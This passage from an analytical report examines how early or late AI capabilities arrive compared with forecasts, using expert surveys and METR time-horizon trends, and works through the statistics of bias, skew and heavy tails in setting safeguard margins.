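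Ten cases are still very few. If the milestone that had not arrived after 45 months had instead arrived in month 44, the corrected median error would be +4 instead of −6. The method also assumes that a milestone with a short observation period has the same prospects as the others. This assumption fails if progress has sped up and most of the short periods belong to recent forecasts.

### The 2016 survey of AI researchers

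The best real cohort of forecasts comes from AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, which asked machine-learning researchers about 32 milestones, from folding laundry to winning at poker. For each milestone, some of the 352 respondents estimated how many years it would take to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being "feasible", meaning that one of the best-funded laboratories could achieve it within a year if it chose to.

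Levermore (2023) graded the list for the think tank Rethink Priorities and found that 10 milestones had happened by February 2023, with a plausible range of 7 to 15. The experts' probabilities implied about 9. Levermore also computed a *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the forecast probability of an event and the outcome (1 if it happened, 0 if not). Lower scores are better. The experts scored 0.21, against 0.25 for someone who always answers 50%. Multiplying all their waiting times by 1.5 would have worsened the score to about 0.27, and dividing them by 1.5 would have worsened it to 0.29. On this evidence, the dates were neither too early nor too late overall.

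A few months later, Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* counted six milestones that came early and six that came late. Its dates also show how much censoring matters. The 11 milestones with an arrival date took a median of 60% of their forecast horizon, which looks like a strong lean toward early arrival. Applying the Kaplan–Meier method to all 32 milestones, with 2023 as the end of observation, raises the median to 120%, which is slightly late.

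Much depends on the grading, though. *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, the forum version of Levermore's assessment, drew objections to several verdicts:

- Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Impacts argued that language models shouldn't count for the sorting milestones, because the questions called for a particular kind of neural network.
- DeepMind's AlphaStar had beaten 99.8% of human StarCraft players but not the very best, so Levermore changed that milestone to "not achieved". It is an awkward one to judge in any case, since AlphaStar differed from human players in its speed and in how it saw the game, as AI Impacts' *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* explains.
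- Levermore had found no public proof that AI could earn high marks for a school history essay, while Alexander counted this as achieved in 2023.

Changing the StarCraft verdict and one other raised the experts' Brier score from 0.19 to 0.21, according to Rethink Priorities. Counting the essay would have raised it to 0.24, barely better than always answering 50%. But the stretched and shortened forecasts would then both have scored 0.29, which is still worse, so the finding that the dates were not generally too early or too late is more robust than the finding that the experts were skilled.

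Experts were forecasting when milestones would become feasible, and a milestone can be feasible before anyone achieves it. They gave a 90% chance that AI would be able to beat the best human players at the video game Angry Birds within six years. It hadn't, probably because no major laboratory had seriously tried. Levermore guessed that with a year's effort, laboratories would have had a 40–50% chance of achieving two of four such neglected milestones. If two of the overdue milestones, Angry Birds and learning Atari games in 20 minutes, had been feasible on time, the corrected median would fall from 120% to 100% of the horizon.

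Nobody seems to have regraded all 32 milestones since 2023, although the median dates for 28 of them have now passed. By Alexander's dates, eight of the 28 arrived on time or early and nine did not. Nobody has settled whether the other 11 arrived on time. They include reading a text aloud like a human, assembling any LEGO set and outrunning the best humans over five kilometers. If the experts' medians were right, about six of these 11 should have arrived on time.

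Two milestones in mathematics arrived decades before the experts' median forecasts. The median for proving theorems worthy of top journals was 2066, about 40 years too late. By August 2026, AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions with formally checked proofs or counterexamples, according to Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). The median for matching the top competitors in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for undergraduates, was 2051. Several AI systems earned perfect scores at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, so AI has almost certainly reached this milestone too, about 25 years early.

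Adding only these two to the 2023 list and recomputing the average would bring back the censoring problem, but counting failures across the full list avoids it. With a three-year margin, planners would have been late for 8 of the 32 milestones, six graded in 2023 and the two in mathematics. Only two others, deciphering an unknown language and writing a best-selling novel, could still arrive more than three years early, so the margin's final failure rate must be between 25% and 31%. This rate is consistent with the experts' own ranges. For a typical milestone with a ten-year median, they gave a 10% chance of arrival within five years, which implies roughly a 25% chance within seven, and a planner who kept only the median would have missed this.

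### The repeat survey in 2022

AI Impacts asked the same questions again in summer 2022. Alexander, writing in 2023, reports that nine milestones had since come earlier than the median forecast and none had come late. None could have been late by then, because the earliest median on the list was 2024.

Three of the nine (poker, grouping unfamiliar objects and simple Python code) had also happened before the survey. On those three, the respondents were wrong about the state of the field at the time, rather than about its future speed. That leaves six arrivals among 29 milestones. Even if each had a 10% chance, we would expect only about three, so the surprise was real. But a single product, ChatGPT, accounted for five of the six.

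The choice of survey can determine whether a capability counts as early or late. AI could answer simple factual questions better than an expert by 2022. That was a year later than the 2016 survey's median forecast of 2021, but more than four years earlier than the 2022 survey's median of mid-2026. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues compared forecasts for 18 tasks with those from 2016 and found that 15 had moved later. Alexander suggests that people often give a number of years that sounds reasonable, such as five or ten, whatever the current year is.

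### Which questions people ask

A scorer can grade every question on a list correctly and still get a misleading result if the list is unrepresentative. *Hurtling through 2026* uses tasks chosen partly because they were easy to specify, and notes that such tasks are also easier for AI. In January 2026 its author made ten predictions for the end of the year, five with a chance of about 80% and five with about 20%, so about five should come true. If arrivals were spread evenly over the year, about three should have happened by mid-August. Two clearly had (finishing a Pokémon game and solving the hardest Olympiad problem), and two more had on a generous reading. *Hurtling through 2026* concludes that milestones are arriving 30–50% faster than predicted, but a count of two to four fits the original forecast just as well.

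If a question has no fixed end date, forecasts on it can be scored only after the event happens. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the Olympiad question could be scored by mid-2025 because AI had won gold. Excluding this question raises the average probability that superforecasters gave to the actual outcomes from 9.7% to 12.2%, and the experts' average from 24.6% to 30.0%, so both groups look less surprised, though still surprised.

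Publicity can instead bias the record toward late arrival, because a prediction of imminent human-level AI attracts more attention than one of steady progress. *2025 in AI predictions* found that publicized predictions about 2025 mostly overestimated AI. A planner who collected forecasts from headlines could therefore conclude that capabilities arrive later than forecast.

The wording of the question also affects how early an arrival looks. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked some researchers for the year in which machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than humans, and asked others for the probability of this by particular years. Answers to the first question implied a wait of 17 years, and answers to the second implied 34. Levermore scored only forecasts from the first kind of question, which tends to produce earlier dates. The same arrivals would probably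 have looked earlier when compared with forecasts from the second kind.

### Scores that are not dates

Benchmark forecasts with a fixed deadline avoid censoring, because there is a score to check on the day. But measuring their errors in percentage points can make early progress look like a larger miss than equally late progress. Suppose a score doubles every year and the forecast is 20%. Progress that runs a year ahead gives 40%, an error of 20 points, while progress that runs a year behind gives 10%, an error of only 10 points. Near the top of the scale the distortion reverses, because no score can exceed 100%.

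At the start of 2021, the best score on the MATH benchmark was about 7%. In Steinhardt's contest that year, superforecasters predicted about 13% for June 2022. The best score was unlikely to fall, so their forecast could hardly have been more than 6 points too high, but it could have been 87 points too low. The actual score was 50%. The uneven room for error can't account for this miss, because the forecasters had considered anything above 20% extremely unlikely, according to Planned Obsolescence.

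One remedy is to convert scores into a pace of progress relative to the forecast. *AI 2027* expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it rose to only 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* combined this with other measures and estimated that overall progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

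### Ten errors with one cause

If ten forecasters all doubted, as Todd did, that the faster progress after 2024 would last, their ten errors aren't ten independent pieces of evidence. To see how few they are worth, suppose that each error is the sum of a part common to all ten and a part of its own, and let ρ be the share of the variance that comes from the common part. The average of n such errors is only as reliable as the average of

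$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent errors. With ten errors and ρ = 0.5, this is 10/5.5, or 1.8. Adding more forecasts barely helps, because the number can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 2 here. If early and late errors were equally likely, ten independent ones would all be early about once in 1,000 times, but two would both be early one time in four.

The common part of the errors also lowers the measured standard deviation, because it moves all ten errors together and adds nothing to the spread among them. On average, the measured variance is 1 − ρ times the true variance. If the true standard deviation is 12 months and ρ is 0.5, the measured standard deviation will typically be about 8.5 months. A margin computed from it will then be too small even if every error follows a normal distribution.

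One event can also enter the record several times. For AI proving theorems worthy of a top journal, the median forecast was 2066 in the 2016 survey and 2037 in the 2022 survey. In 2023 it was 22 years away, or about 2045, according to the preprint by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024). An arrival in 2026 gives errors of about 40, 11 and 19 years. All three depend on the same breakthrough, though someone could list them as three separate large early errors.

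Dependence between forecast errors is also dangerous for planners because it can make several safeguards late at once. If three safeguards each have a 5% chance of being late and their errors are independent, the chance that all three are late is 1 in 8,000. If one acceleration drives all the errors, it could be close to 1 in 20. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites METR's estimate that Anthropic's AI progress is now about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. An acceleration like that would bring forward many capabilities at once.

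### Early arrivals that survive the corrections

The way forecasts are scored doesn't explain the underestimates in the 2021 contest, because the forecasts for both benchmarks were for a fixed date. On MMLU, the superforecasters predicted 57% and the result was 68%, which they had considered very unlikely. But not every forecaster kept underestimating progress. In 2022, Steinhardt made new forecasts for July 2023, and both results fell near the middle of the predicted range, at the 41st percentile for MATH and the 66th for MMLU.

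The largest individual errors also stand, because no later event can make the virology forecast less than 56 months wrong or move the theorem milestone back to 2066. These cases show that very early arrivals happen. Estimating how often requires the full list of comparable forecasts, which is incomplete for most of these cases.

There is much weaker evidence that AI capabilities generally arrive earlier than forecast. The 2016 cohort was near the middle when last graded, and so were most benchmark forecasts in the AI Digest survey, all of which had the same deadline. One participant in that survey, writing for Planned Obsolescence, was somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue.

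It is too soon to tell for forecasts of more than ten years. A few have failed badly, but the rest of the forecasts made alongside them won't come due for decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that experts have no track record on general human-level AI. We can check shorter forecasts sooner. Researchers could settle the 11 open milestones from 2016 now, and 33 of the 39 tasks in the 2023 survey have median dates of 2033 or earlier. Testing whether forecasters have caught up with the faster pace since 2024 requires predictions they made after noticing it, and most of those have not yet come due.

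## What makes arrival errors lopsided or heavy-tailed, and on which side?

The record of AI forecasts is too incomplete to show the full shape of the errors, but we can work out part of it with arithmetic. A capability can't arrive before the forecast is made, which limits how early it can be, and uncertainty about the pace of progress extends the range of late arrival dates more than the range of early ones. Accelerations and sudden jumps in progress shift the errors toward early arrival.

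### The calendar limit

Let H be the forecast horizon and T the time the capability really takes, both counted from the day of the forecast. The arrival error is then

$$E = H - T, \qquad T > 0, \quad \text{so} \quad E < H$$

A capability forecast for two years from now can't arrive more than 24 months early, because it would have to arrive before the forecast. On the late side there is no limit, since it may take 20 years or never come. (The early limit can fail when forecasters don't know that a capability already exists, as happened with three milestones in the 2022 survey of AI researchers.)

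A normal distribution has no such limit. With no bias and a standard deviation of 12 months, it puts 2.3% of the probability on errors above 24 months. For a two-year forecast, those errors would mean the capability arrived before the forecast was made. Keeping the probability of a miss to 1% would take a 28-month margin, which would guard against arrivals up to four months before the forecast was made.

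Among forecasts of the same length, even a heavy early tail must therefore end at H. The tail can still be heavy below that limit if H is several standard deviations long. On a five-year forecast with a standard deviation of 8 months, an early error of 40 months, or five standard deviations, is possible. On the two-year forecast above, no early error can exceed two standard deviations. A pool of forecasts of different lengths has no single limit. The error of about 334 months for the Millennium-type problem was possible only because the predicted date was almost 30 years away when the forecast was made.

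The time needed to build a safeguard lowers the practical limit further. If a safeguard takes 12 months to build, the largest usable margin on a two-year forecast is 12 months.

### Errors as ratios

One way around the calendar limit is to divide the two waiting times instead of subtracting them. The logarithm of the ratio,

$$\ln\frac{H}{T}$$

is positive for early arrivals and has no limit on either side. Arriving in half the forecast time gives +0.69 and taking twice as long gives −0.69, so on a four-year forecast, 24 months early counts the same as 48 months late.

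Suppose these logarithms follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.69, so that a typical error is a factor of two. On a four-year forecast, the earliest 5% of arrivals come at least 33 months early and the latest 5% come at least 102 months late. Errors that are symmetric as ratios are therefore strongly skewed toward late arrival when measured in months.

On this scale, we can ask whether the early tail is heavy. If its solution holds, the Millennium-type problem took 6% of its forecast time. An error that early should happen about once in 40,000 forecasts if the standard deviation is a factor of two, but about once in 190 if it is a factor of three. Whether this case is evidence of a heavy tail therefore depends on the standard deviation, which nobody has measured well.

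Ratios are useful for comparing errors across forecasts of different lengths if errors grow roughly in proportion to the horizon, but they work badly for very short forecasts. A capability expected in 30 days that arrives tomorrow is early by a factor of 30, and so is one expected in 30 years that arrives in one year, yet the first error leaves a planner only 29 fewer days to prepare. Safeguards take months to build, so a planner who estimates the tail in ratios has to convert the result back into months.

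### An uncertain rate of progress

Suppose a capability is six doublings away on some measure of AI performance. If performance doubles r times a year, the wait is

$$T = \frac{6}{r}$$

Six doublings take 3 years at the expected rate of two a year, 2 years at three a year, and 6 years at one a year. An error of one doubling a year in the forecast rate therefore means that the capability arrives either 12 months earlier or 36 months later than expected. If the three rates are equally likely, the average wait is 3 years and 8 months, so an unbiased forecast of the rate gives dates that are 8 months too early on average.

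The late side can be very long. If r could be close to zero, the chance of waiting longer than some time t eventually falls only in proportion to 1/t, so doubling t only halves the chance. With a tail this heavy, the average wait is infinite. The early side is short because each increase in speed saves less time than the last. Going from two doublings a year to three saves 12 months, and going from three to four saves only another six.

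The direction of the skew depends on which quantity the forecaster has symmetric uncertainty about. If the doubling time is 6 months, give or take 2, a capability six doublings away will arrive in 24, 36 or 48 months, so the errors are symmetric. Symmetric uncertainty about the growth rate implies different tails, though forecasters may think they are expressing the same uncertainty either way.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) provides a real example. It introduced METR's time horizon, here the task length at which a model succeeds half the time rather than 80% of the time. OpenAI's o1 had a time horizon of 39 minutes. If the time horizon doubles every 218 days, AI would reach 167 hours, a month of full-time work, about 4.8 years after o1's release. Doubling the doubling time would delay that date by 4.8 years, while halving it would bring the date 2.4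 years closer. An error of a factor of two in o1's time horizon matters much less, since it is one doubling and moves the date by 0.6 years either way.

### Random progress toward a threshold

Even if forecasters knew the long-run rate exactly, progress would not be perfectly smooth. A simple model adds random ups and downs to a steady trend and counts the capability as arrived when the path first touches the threshold. Mathematicians call this the *first-passage time*. If the ups and downs follow Brownian motion, the standard model of continuous random movement, the waiting time has an *inverse Gaussian distribution*. For K doublings, an average rate r and fluctuations of size s, its density is

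$$f(t) = \frac{K}{s\sqrt{2\pi t^3}}\exp\left(-\frac{(K - rt)^2}{2s^2t}\right)$$

Louis Bachelier derived this distribution in 1900 as the time a stock takes to reach a certain price. The average wait is K/r, the same as without fluctuations. The waiting times are skewed toward late arrival because a path that falls behind needs longer to reach the threshold and is exposed to more random movement in the meantime. Their skewness is 3s/√(Kr), where zero means symmetric.

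The table compares this with an uncertain but steady rate, for a forecast that six doublings will take 36 months. In the first column, r is normally distributed with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5. In the second, r is exactly 2, but progress is typically off by one doubling after a year.

| | Uncertain, steady rate | Known rate, random progress |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest 5% of arrivals | at least 10 months early | at least 14 months early |
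| Earliest 1% | at least 13 months early | at least 18 months early |
| Latest 5% | at least 25 months late | at least 19 months late |
| Latest 1% | at least 50 months late | at least 31 months late |

Random progress and an uncertain rate of progress both skew errors toward late arrival, but the uncertain rate does so much more. With random progress, about 56% of capabilities arrive before the forecast date, because many small early errors balance fewer but larger late ones. This skew shrinks for distant thresholds as good and bad luck average out, but uncertainty about the rate doesn't average out.

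Both models assume that the rate stays constant between the forecast and the arrival, but for AI the rate has changed. A planner therefore has more reason to worry about extreme early arrivals than these sources of error alone would suggest.

### Accelerations and jumps

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests that assumption on four measures of AI progress. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to early data and checked how well each predicted later results, mainly those in the following six months. On three measures (a general index of capabilities, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests), progress since 2023 had clearly sped up. Two separate straight lines described the data best, one for ordinary models and one for *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering. The reasoning models began with a one-off jump, then improved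 two to three times as fast as ordinary models. Several smoothly accelerating curves also did well, so the exact pattern is uncertain.

The fourth measure, a set of machine-learning problems called WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. Models get five attempts and no outside tools. It has only about a year of data from before the reasoning models, so a change would be hard to detect. But Epoch AI also points out that the other three measures focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers and companies can easily train models.

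A jump and a faster trend produce different errors. If performance grows by two doublings a year and suddenly jumps by two, every capability further away than that arrives a year early. The error is the same for a two-year forecast as for a ten-year one. A steady acceleration hurts long forecasts more. Suppose the rate starts at two doublings a year and itself doubles every year. K doublings then take

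$$T = \log_2\left(1 + \frac{K\ln 2}{2}\right) \text{ years}$$

| Doublings needed | Forecast at the old rate | Actual wait | Error | Share of horizon used up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 36 months | 19 months | +17 months | 54% |
| 12 | 72 months | 28 months | +44 months | 39% |
| 24 | 144 months | 39 months | +105 months | 27% |

The AI record looks a little like this, with the longest forecasts among those furthest off. Censoring creates the same appearance, though.

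AI itself may now be driving a further acceleration. METR estimates that progress at Anthropic is roughly twice as fast as it was from March 2024 to October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR thinks AI's contribution to research probably accounts for most of the increase. Outsiders can't fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

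METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times the old rate also shows how errors can lean early and still be skewed late. A capability forecast to take 36 months at the old rate would take 28 months at 1.3 times that rate, 18 months at twice the rate and 12 months at three times. The acceleration makes all three arrivals early, by 8, 18 and 24 months. But the slow case arrives 10 months after the middle one and the fast case only 6 months before it, so uncertainty about the size of the acceleration makes the late side longer.

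### METR's time horizons

The time horizon is the clearest case of a published trend that a planner could have used and then checked. Kwa and colleagues put the horizon of the best model of early 2025, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at around 50 minutes, which METR later revised to an hour. They found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Growing from 1 hour to 27 hours takes about 4.75 doublings (log₂ 27), or 33 months at that rate. Counting from March 2025, the trend would reach 27 hours around December 2027.

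In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models. This was 20 months after the original forecast, so the capability arrived about 13 months early, after 60% of the forecast period. The average doubling time between the two measurements is 4.2 months, and METR's latest estimate is about 3.6 months.

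The 2025 paper also contained a faster trend, with a doubling time of 104 days, based on very few models, all from 2024. At that rate, AI would have reached 27 hours in late July 2026, so the November result was up to four months late. Using the longer and statistically safer record produced the larger error.

The size of the slow trend's error also depends on the tasks, which METR has changed twice since the paper. METR (2026) enlarged the set from 170 to 228 tasks in January and more than doubled the number that take people at least eight hours, from 14 to 31. It had measured human times for only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. On the new set, two versions of GPT-4 scored 35% and 57% lower than before, and GPT-5 scored 55% higher. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the models hadn't changed.

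That task set soon became too easy. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has warned since May 2026 that the set can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. The 27-hour figure comes from newer and harder tasks. Estimates from the old set had also become sensitive to the statistical model used to calculate them. In March, correcting one mistake in that model lowered the time horizons of recent AI models by up to 20% (METR, 2026).

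Still, these problems are unlikely to explain the whole error. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried. The time horizons were less certain, and a systematic mistake in the human completion times could move them by a factor of 2.3. If the new tasks overstate the time horizon by that much relative to the old ones, the true figure would be about 12 hours. The seven-month trend would have reached 12 hours in April 2027, still five months after the November report. If the new tasks understate the time horizon by the same factor, the error rises to about 22 months.

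There was even a reason to expect a slowdown. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, while difficulty rises steadily beyond that. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Those easy doublings were part of the older trend but not of the 2025 forecast.

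The result applies to self-contained tasks with checkable answers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the same METR update found weaker results on tasks that need judgment. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark extrapolations with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated task lengths are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 18 months at the latest pace. If a safety threshold concerns messy real work, a delay of that size would more than cancel the 13 months.

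Kwa and colleagues warned that most of their uncertainty came from possible changes in the trend and differences between test tasks and real ones. Their 80% range for when AI will handle one-month tasks, which was about two years wide and centered on late 2029, included neither source, so a planner who relied on it would have underestimated the uncertainty. If the latest pace holds, AI will handle one-month tasks around September 2027, before the range begins.

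### Averaging two trends

Forecasting halfway between an old trend and a new one, as Todd does, is common and often sensible. Suppose a capability is six doublings away. It would take 42 months at the old doubling time of seven months, and 24 months at the new one of four. A forecaster who can't tell which trend will hold might forecast 33 months. The capability then arrives nine months early if the new trend continues and nine months late if the old one returns.

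If the odds are even, this forecast is unbiased, but all forecasts that depend on the same trend will miss in the same direction. None of them will hit the middle date, because no trend leads to it.

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a forecast of this kind. In January 2026, the longest measured time horizon was about five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra, who now works at METR, raised this to 24 hours because progress might have sped up, and thought there was a 20% chance of more than 40. In February, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. Cotra concluded that the 24-hour forecast was much too low and guessed over 100 hours by the end of the year.

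By November, the original forecast looked better than its replacement. METR's 27 hours was far below the replacement's 100 and only slightly above the original's 24, which made the January forecast at least a month early. The newer tasks are harder, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Even so, a forecaster can overcorrect after one surprising result, particularly one with such a wide confidence interval.

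Expected jumps sometimes fail to appear. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) reviews an earlier argument that time horizons might reach eight hours by August 2025, as companies greatly increased trial-and-error training. GPT-5's time horizon was a little over two hours. Progress in 2025 was perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, with no very large jump. Lists of surprising AI results tend to leave out predicted jumps that didn't happen.

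### Two normal distributions can make a heavy tail

Rare breaks in a trend can produce heavy-tailed errors on their own. Suppose that on a five-year forecast the trend holds 90% of the time, and the error is then normal with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 6 months. The other 10% of the time the trend breaks, and the error follows a wider normal distribution. The table shows two versions, with the figures for a single normal distribution of the same overall average and standard deviation in brackets.

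| | Breaks go either way | Breaks mostly bring early arrivals |
|---|---|---|
| Error after a break | average 0, standard deviation 18 | average +18, standard deviation 12 |
| Average of all errors | 0 | +1.8 months |
| Standard deviation of all errors | 8.0 months | 8.7 months |
| More than 12 months early | 4.6% (6.8%) | 9.0% (12.1%) |
| More than 24 months early | 0.9% (0.1%) | 3.1% (0.5%) |
| More than 24 months late | 0.9% (0.1%) | 0.005% (0.2%) |

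In both versions, early errors of more than 24 months are about six times as frequent as the single normal distribution predicts, but early errors of more than 12 months are less frequent than it predicts. The rare breaks inflate the standard deviation, so the normal distribution overestimates the chance of moderate errors and underestimates the chance of extreme ones. The first version has heavy tails but no bias or skew. The second has a small early bias, a strong early skew and a heavy tail on the early side only.

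Far enough out, these tails fall as fast as those of the wider normal distribution, so they never become as heavy as the late tail that an uncertain rate produces. Uncertainty about the standard deviation itself has a similar effect and leads to Student's t distribution.

A short record can easily miss the breaks. Ten independent forecasts would contain none 35% of the time, and the measured standard deviation would then be around 6 months. If one break affects all ten forecasts together, as an acceleration in AI might, the record will miss it 90% of the time. The other 10% of the time, all ten errors come from the break, and the record shows a large early bias instead of a heavy tail.

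Mixing short and long forecasts produces heavy tails, just as mixing quiet periods and breaks does. Suppose errors are normal with a standard deviation of 40% of the horizon, and a record contains nine two-year forecasts for every 30-year one. The overall standard deviation is 46 months, and early errors more than three times that size are about 12 times as frequent as under a single normal distribution with the same standard deviation. The excess comes entirely from pooling, since the errors at each forecast length are normal.

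### Tails drawn through survey answers

Planners who use a survey often get an early tail that no respondent stated. Large surveys of AI researchers ask each person for only three points, such as the dates by which they see a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of a capability arriving. Analysts then fit a curve through or near these points, and the dates for any probability below 10% depend on the curve they choose.

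In the 2023 survey, the median answers for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people were 5, 20 and 50 years. The table shows three standard curves fitted to the first two answers, as if one person had given all three. The fourth option spreads the first 10% of probability evenly over the first five years.

| Curve | Chance of arrival within a year | When the chance reaches 1% |
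|---|---|---|
| Lognormal (normal in the logarithm of the wait) | 0.3% | 19 months |
| Gamma (a common curve for waiting times) | 1.0% | 12 months |
| Even spread up to the 10% answer | 2.0% | 6 months |
| Normal | 5.2% | before the survey |

The normal curve is wrong because it puts 4.4% of the probability before the day of the survey. The other curves all match the 10% answer, but their probabilities of arrival within a year differ by up to a factor of seven. The gamma curve also comes close to the 90% answer (53 years, compared with 50 in the survey), but a good fit at 50 years is little evidence of accuracy over the first 12 months.

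Adamczewski (2024), *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found further problems in the published analyses, which used gamma curves. A gamma curve has two adjustable numbers, so it can match two answers exactly but generally not three. The fitting method minimized squared differences in probability, so it penalized a change from 50% to 55% and one from 94% to 99% equally, although the second cuts the chance of no arrival by five-sixths. When a curve couldn't fit all three answers, it sometimes matched only two, and the one it missed was always the 10% or the 90% answer. One respondent's 90% became 99.98%. In another case, the odds at the 10% answer were off by a factor of 13, enough to turn 10% into either 59% or less than 1%.

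These mistakes hardly affected the survey's combined forecast. It barely moved when Adamczewski tried several other families of curves, as well as curves that pass through all three points, probably because most individual fits were acceptable. That is reassuring about the middle of the forecast, but there are no survey answers to test the curves at 1%.

How analysts combine respondents' answers has a larger effect on the early tail. The average probability that machines could do every task within ten years was 18%, but the median was 10%, because a minority who expect early arrival pull up the average and hardly affect the median. The question's wording matters even more. The average forecast reached a 50% chance in 2047 when the question was about all tasks and in 2116 when it was about all occupations, though the two should mean nearly the same thing. A planner who relies on one of these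 curves has therefore chosen much of the early tail before observing any forecast errors.

### Bias, skew and heavy tails in the AI evidence

An early *bias* is well supported for forecasts that applied the pre-2024 pace of progress to programming and mathematics. METR's trend was about 13 months too slow over 20 months, and progress accelerated on three of Epoch AI's four measures. This evidence doesn't extend to AI capabilities in general. The 2016 survey's errors were not clearly early or late when it was last graded, and progress on judgment and real work has been slower than on benchmarks.

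The direction of the skew is unknown because censoring hides many of the late errors. When errors are measured in months, an uncertain rate of progress and random progress both skew them toward late arrival, although the famous early misses make them look skewed toward early arrival. Only breaks in the trend that mostly bring early arrivals would reverse that late skew.

Heavy tails are plausible but unproven. Some early errors have been enormous, but most of the largest come from forecasts made ten or more years ahead. Pooling these with shorter-range forecasts is enough to make a tail look heavy. There is also good evidence of one major break in the trend, around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, and weaker evidence of another in 2026, but one or two breaks are too few to show how often they happen. To tell a heavy tail from a bias, researchers would need forecasts over similar time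 spans from several periods, some with a break and some without.

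## When does a margin based on standard deviations leave too little time?

Bias, skew and heavy tails affect a margin in different ways, and their effects also depend on how small a risk the planner wants. Suppose forecast errors have a standard deviation of 12 months. A planner who assumes the errors are unbiased and normal would set a margin of 1.645 × 12 = 19.7 months for a 5% chance that the margin is too short, or 2.326 × 12 = 27.9 months for a 1% chance. In most of the examples below, the standard deviation is 12 months, but the errors are either biased or not normal.

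### Bias

Suppose the errors are normal but capabilities arrive 6 months early on average. The 19.7-month margin then reaches only 13.7 months past the average, which is 1.145 standard deviations:

$$P(E > 19.7) = P\left(Z > \frac{19.7 - 6}{12}\right) = 12.6\%$$

The planner accepted a 5% risk, but the actual risk is two and a half times as high. The 27.9-month margin fails 3.4% of the time, more than three times the intended 1%. Even a 3-month bias raises the 5% risk to about 8%, and a 12-month bias raises it to 26%. For comparison, the forecast from METR's seven-month trend was about 13 months too late for 27-hour tasks.

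A planner who knows about the bias can add 6 months to the margin, which restores both probabilities. Measuring the errors from zero instead of from their average, so that the bias counts as part of the spread, adds only 2.4 months. The spread becomes √(12² + 6²) = 13.4 months and the margin becomes 22.1 months, which still fails 9% of the time. The increase is too small because this method treats a bias in one direction as extra spread in both.

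### Skew toward early arrival

Now remove the bias and make the errors lopsided. A convenient model is the *exponential distribution*, in which each extra month of error is less likely than the last by the same proportion. If X follows this distribution with an average of 1, then E = 12(X − 1) has an average of zero and a standard deviation of 12 months. No capability is more than a year late, but some are several years early. The miss probability is

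$$P(E > m) = e^{-(1 + m/12)}$$

Setting this to 5% gives a margin of 12(ln 20 − 1) = 23.9 months, about four more than the normal distribution suggests. Setting it to 1% gives 43.3 months, which is 15 more. A margin chosen from the normal distribution to fail 5% of the time would fail 7.1% of the time, and one chosen to fail 1% of the time would fail 3.6% of the time, so the skew matters far more to a cautious planner. The skew slightly lowers the risk for a planner whose margin is only one standard deviation, because 12 months fails 13.5% of the time instead of 15.9%.

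This kind of skew is easy to overlook. In this example, 63% of capabilities arrive late, and the median one is almost four months late. Someone who only counted early and late arrivals would conclude that the forecasts were too optimistic and might shorten the margin.

The example needs a long forecast horizon. On a five-year forecast, the curve puts only 0.25% of the probability on arrivals before the forecast was made, which is small enough to ignore. On a two-year forecast, that share would be 5%, so errors on short forecasts can't have both this shape and a 12-month standard deviation.

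### Late misses that make the margin too large

If we reverse the signs, so that no capability is more than 12 months early but some are years late, the standard deviation is still 12 months. The margin needed falls to 11.4 months for a 5% risk and 11.9 months for a 1% risk. A planner who used the 19.7-month margin from a normal distribution would never be late, but would start each safeguard more than eight months sooner than a 5% risk requires. With the same standard deviation, the 5% margin can therefore be either 11 or 24 months, depending on which side the large errors are on.

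One late arrival can distort a margin based on a short record. For example, 20 errors with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 6 months give a symmetric 5% margin of 9.9 months. If one more capability arrives four years late, the standard deviation doubles to 12 months and the margin doubles to about 20 months, although none of the early errors has changed.

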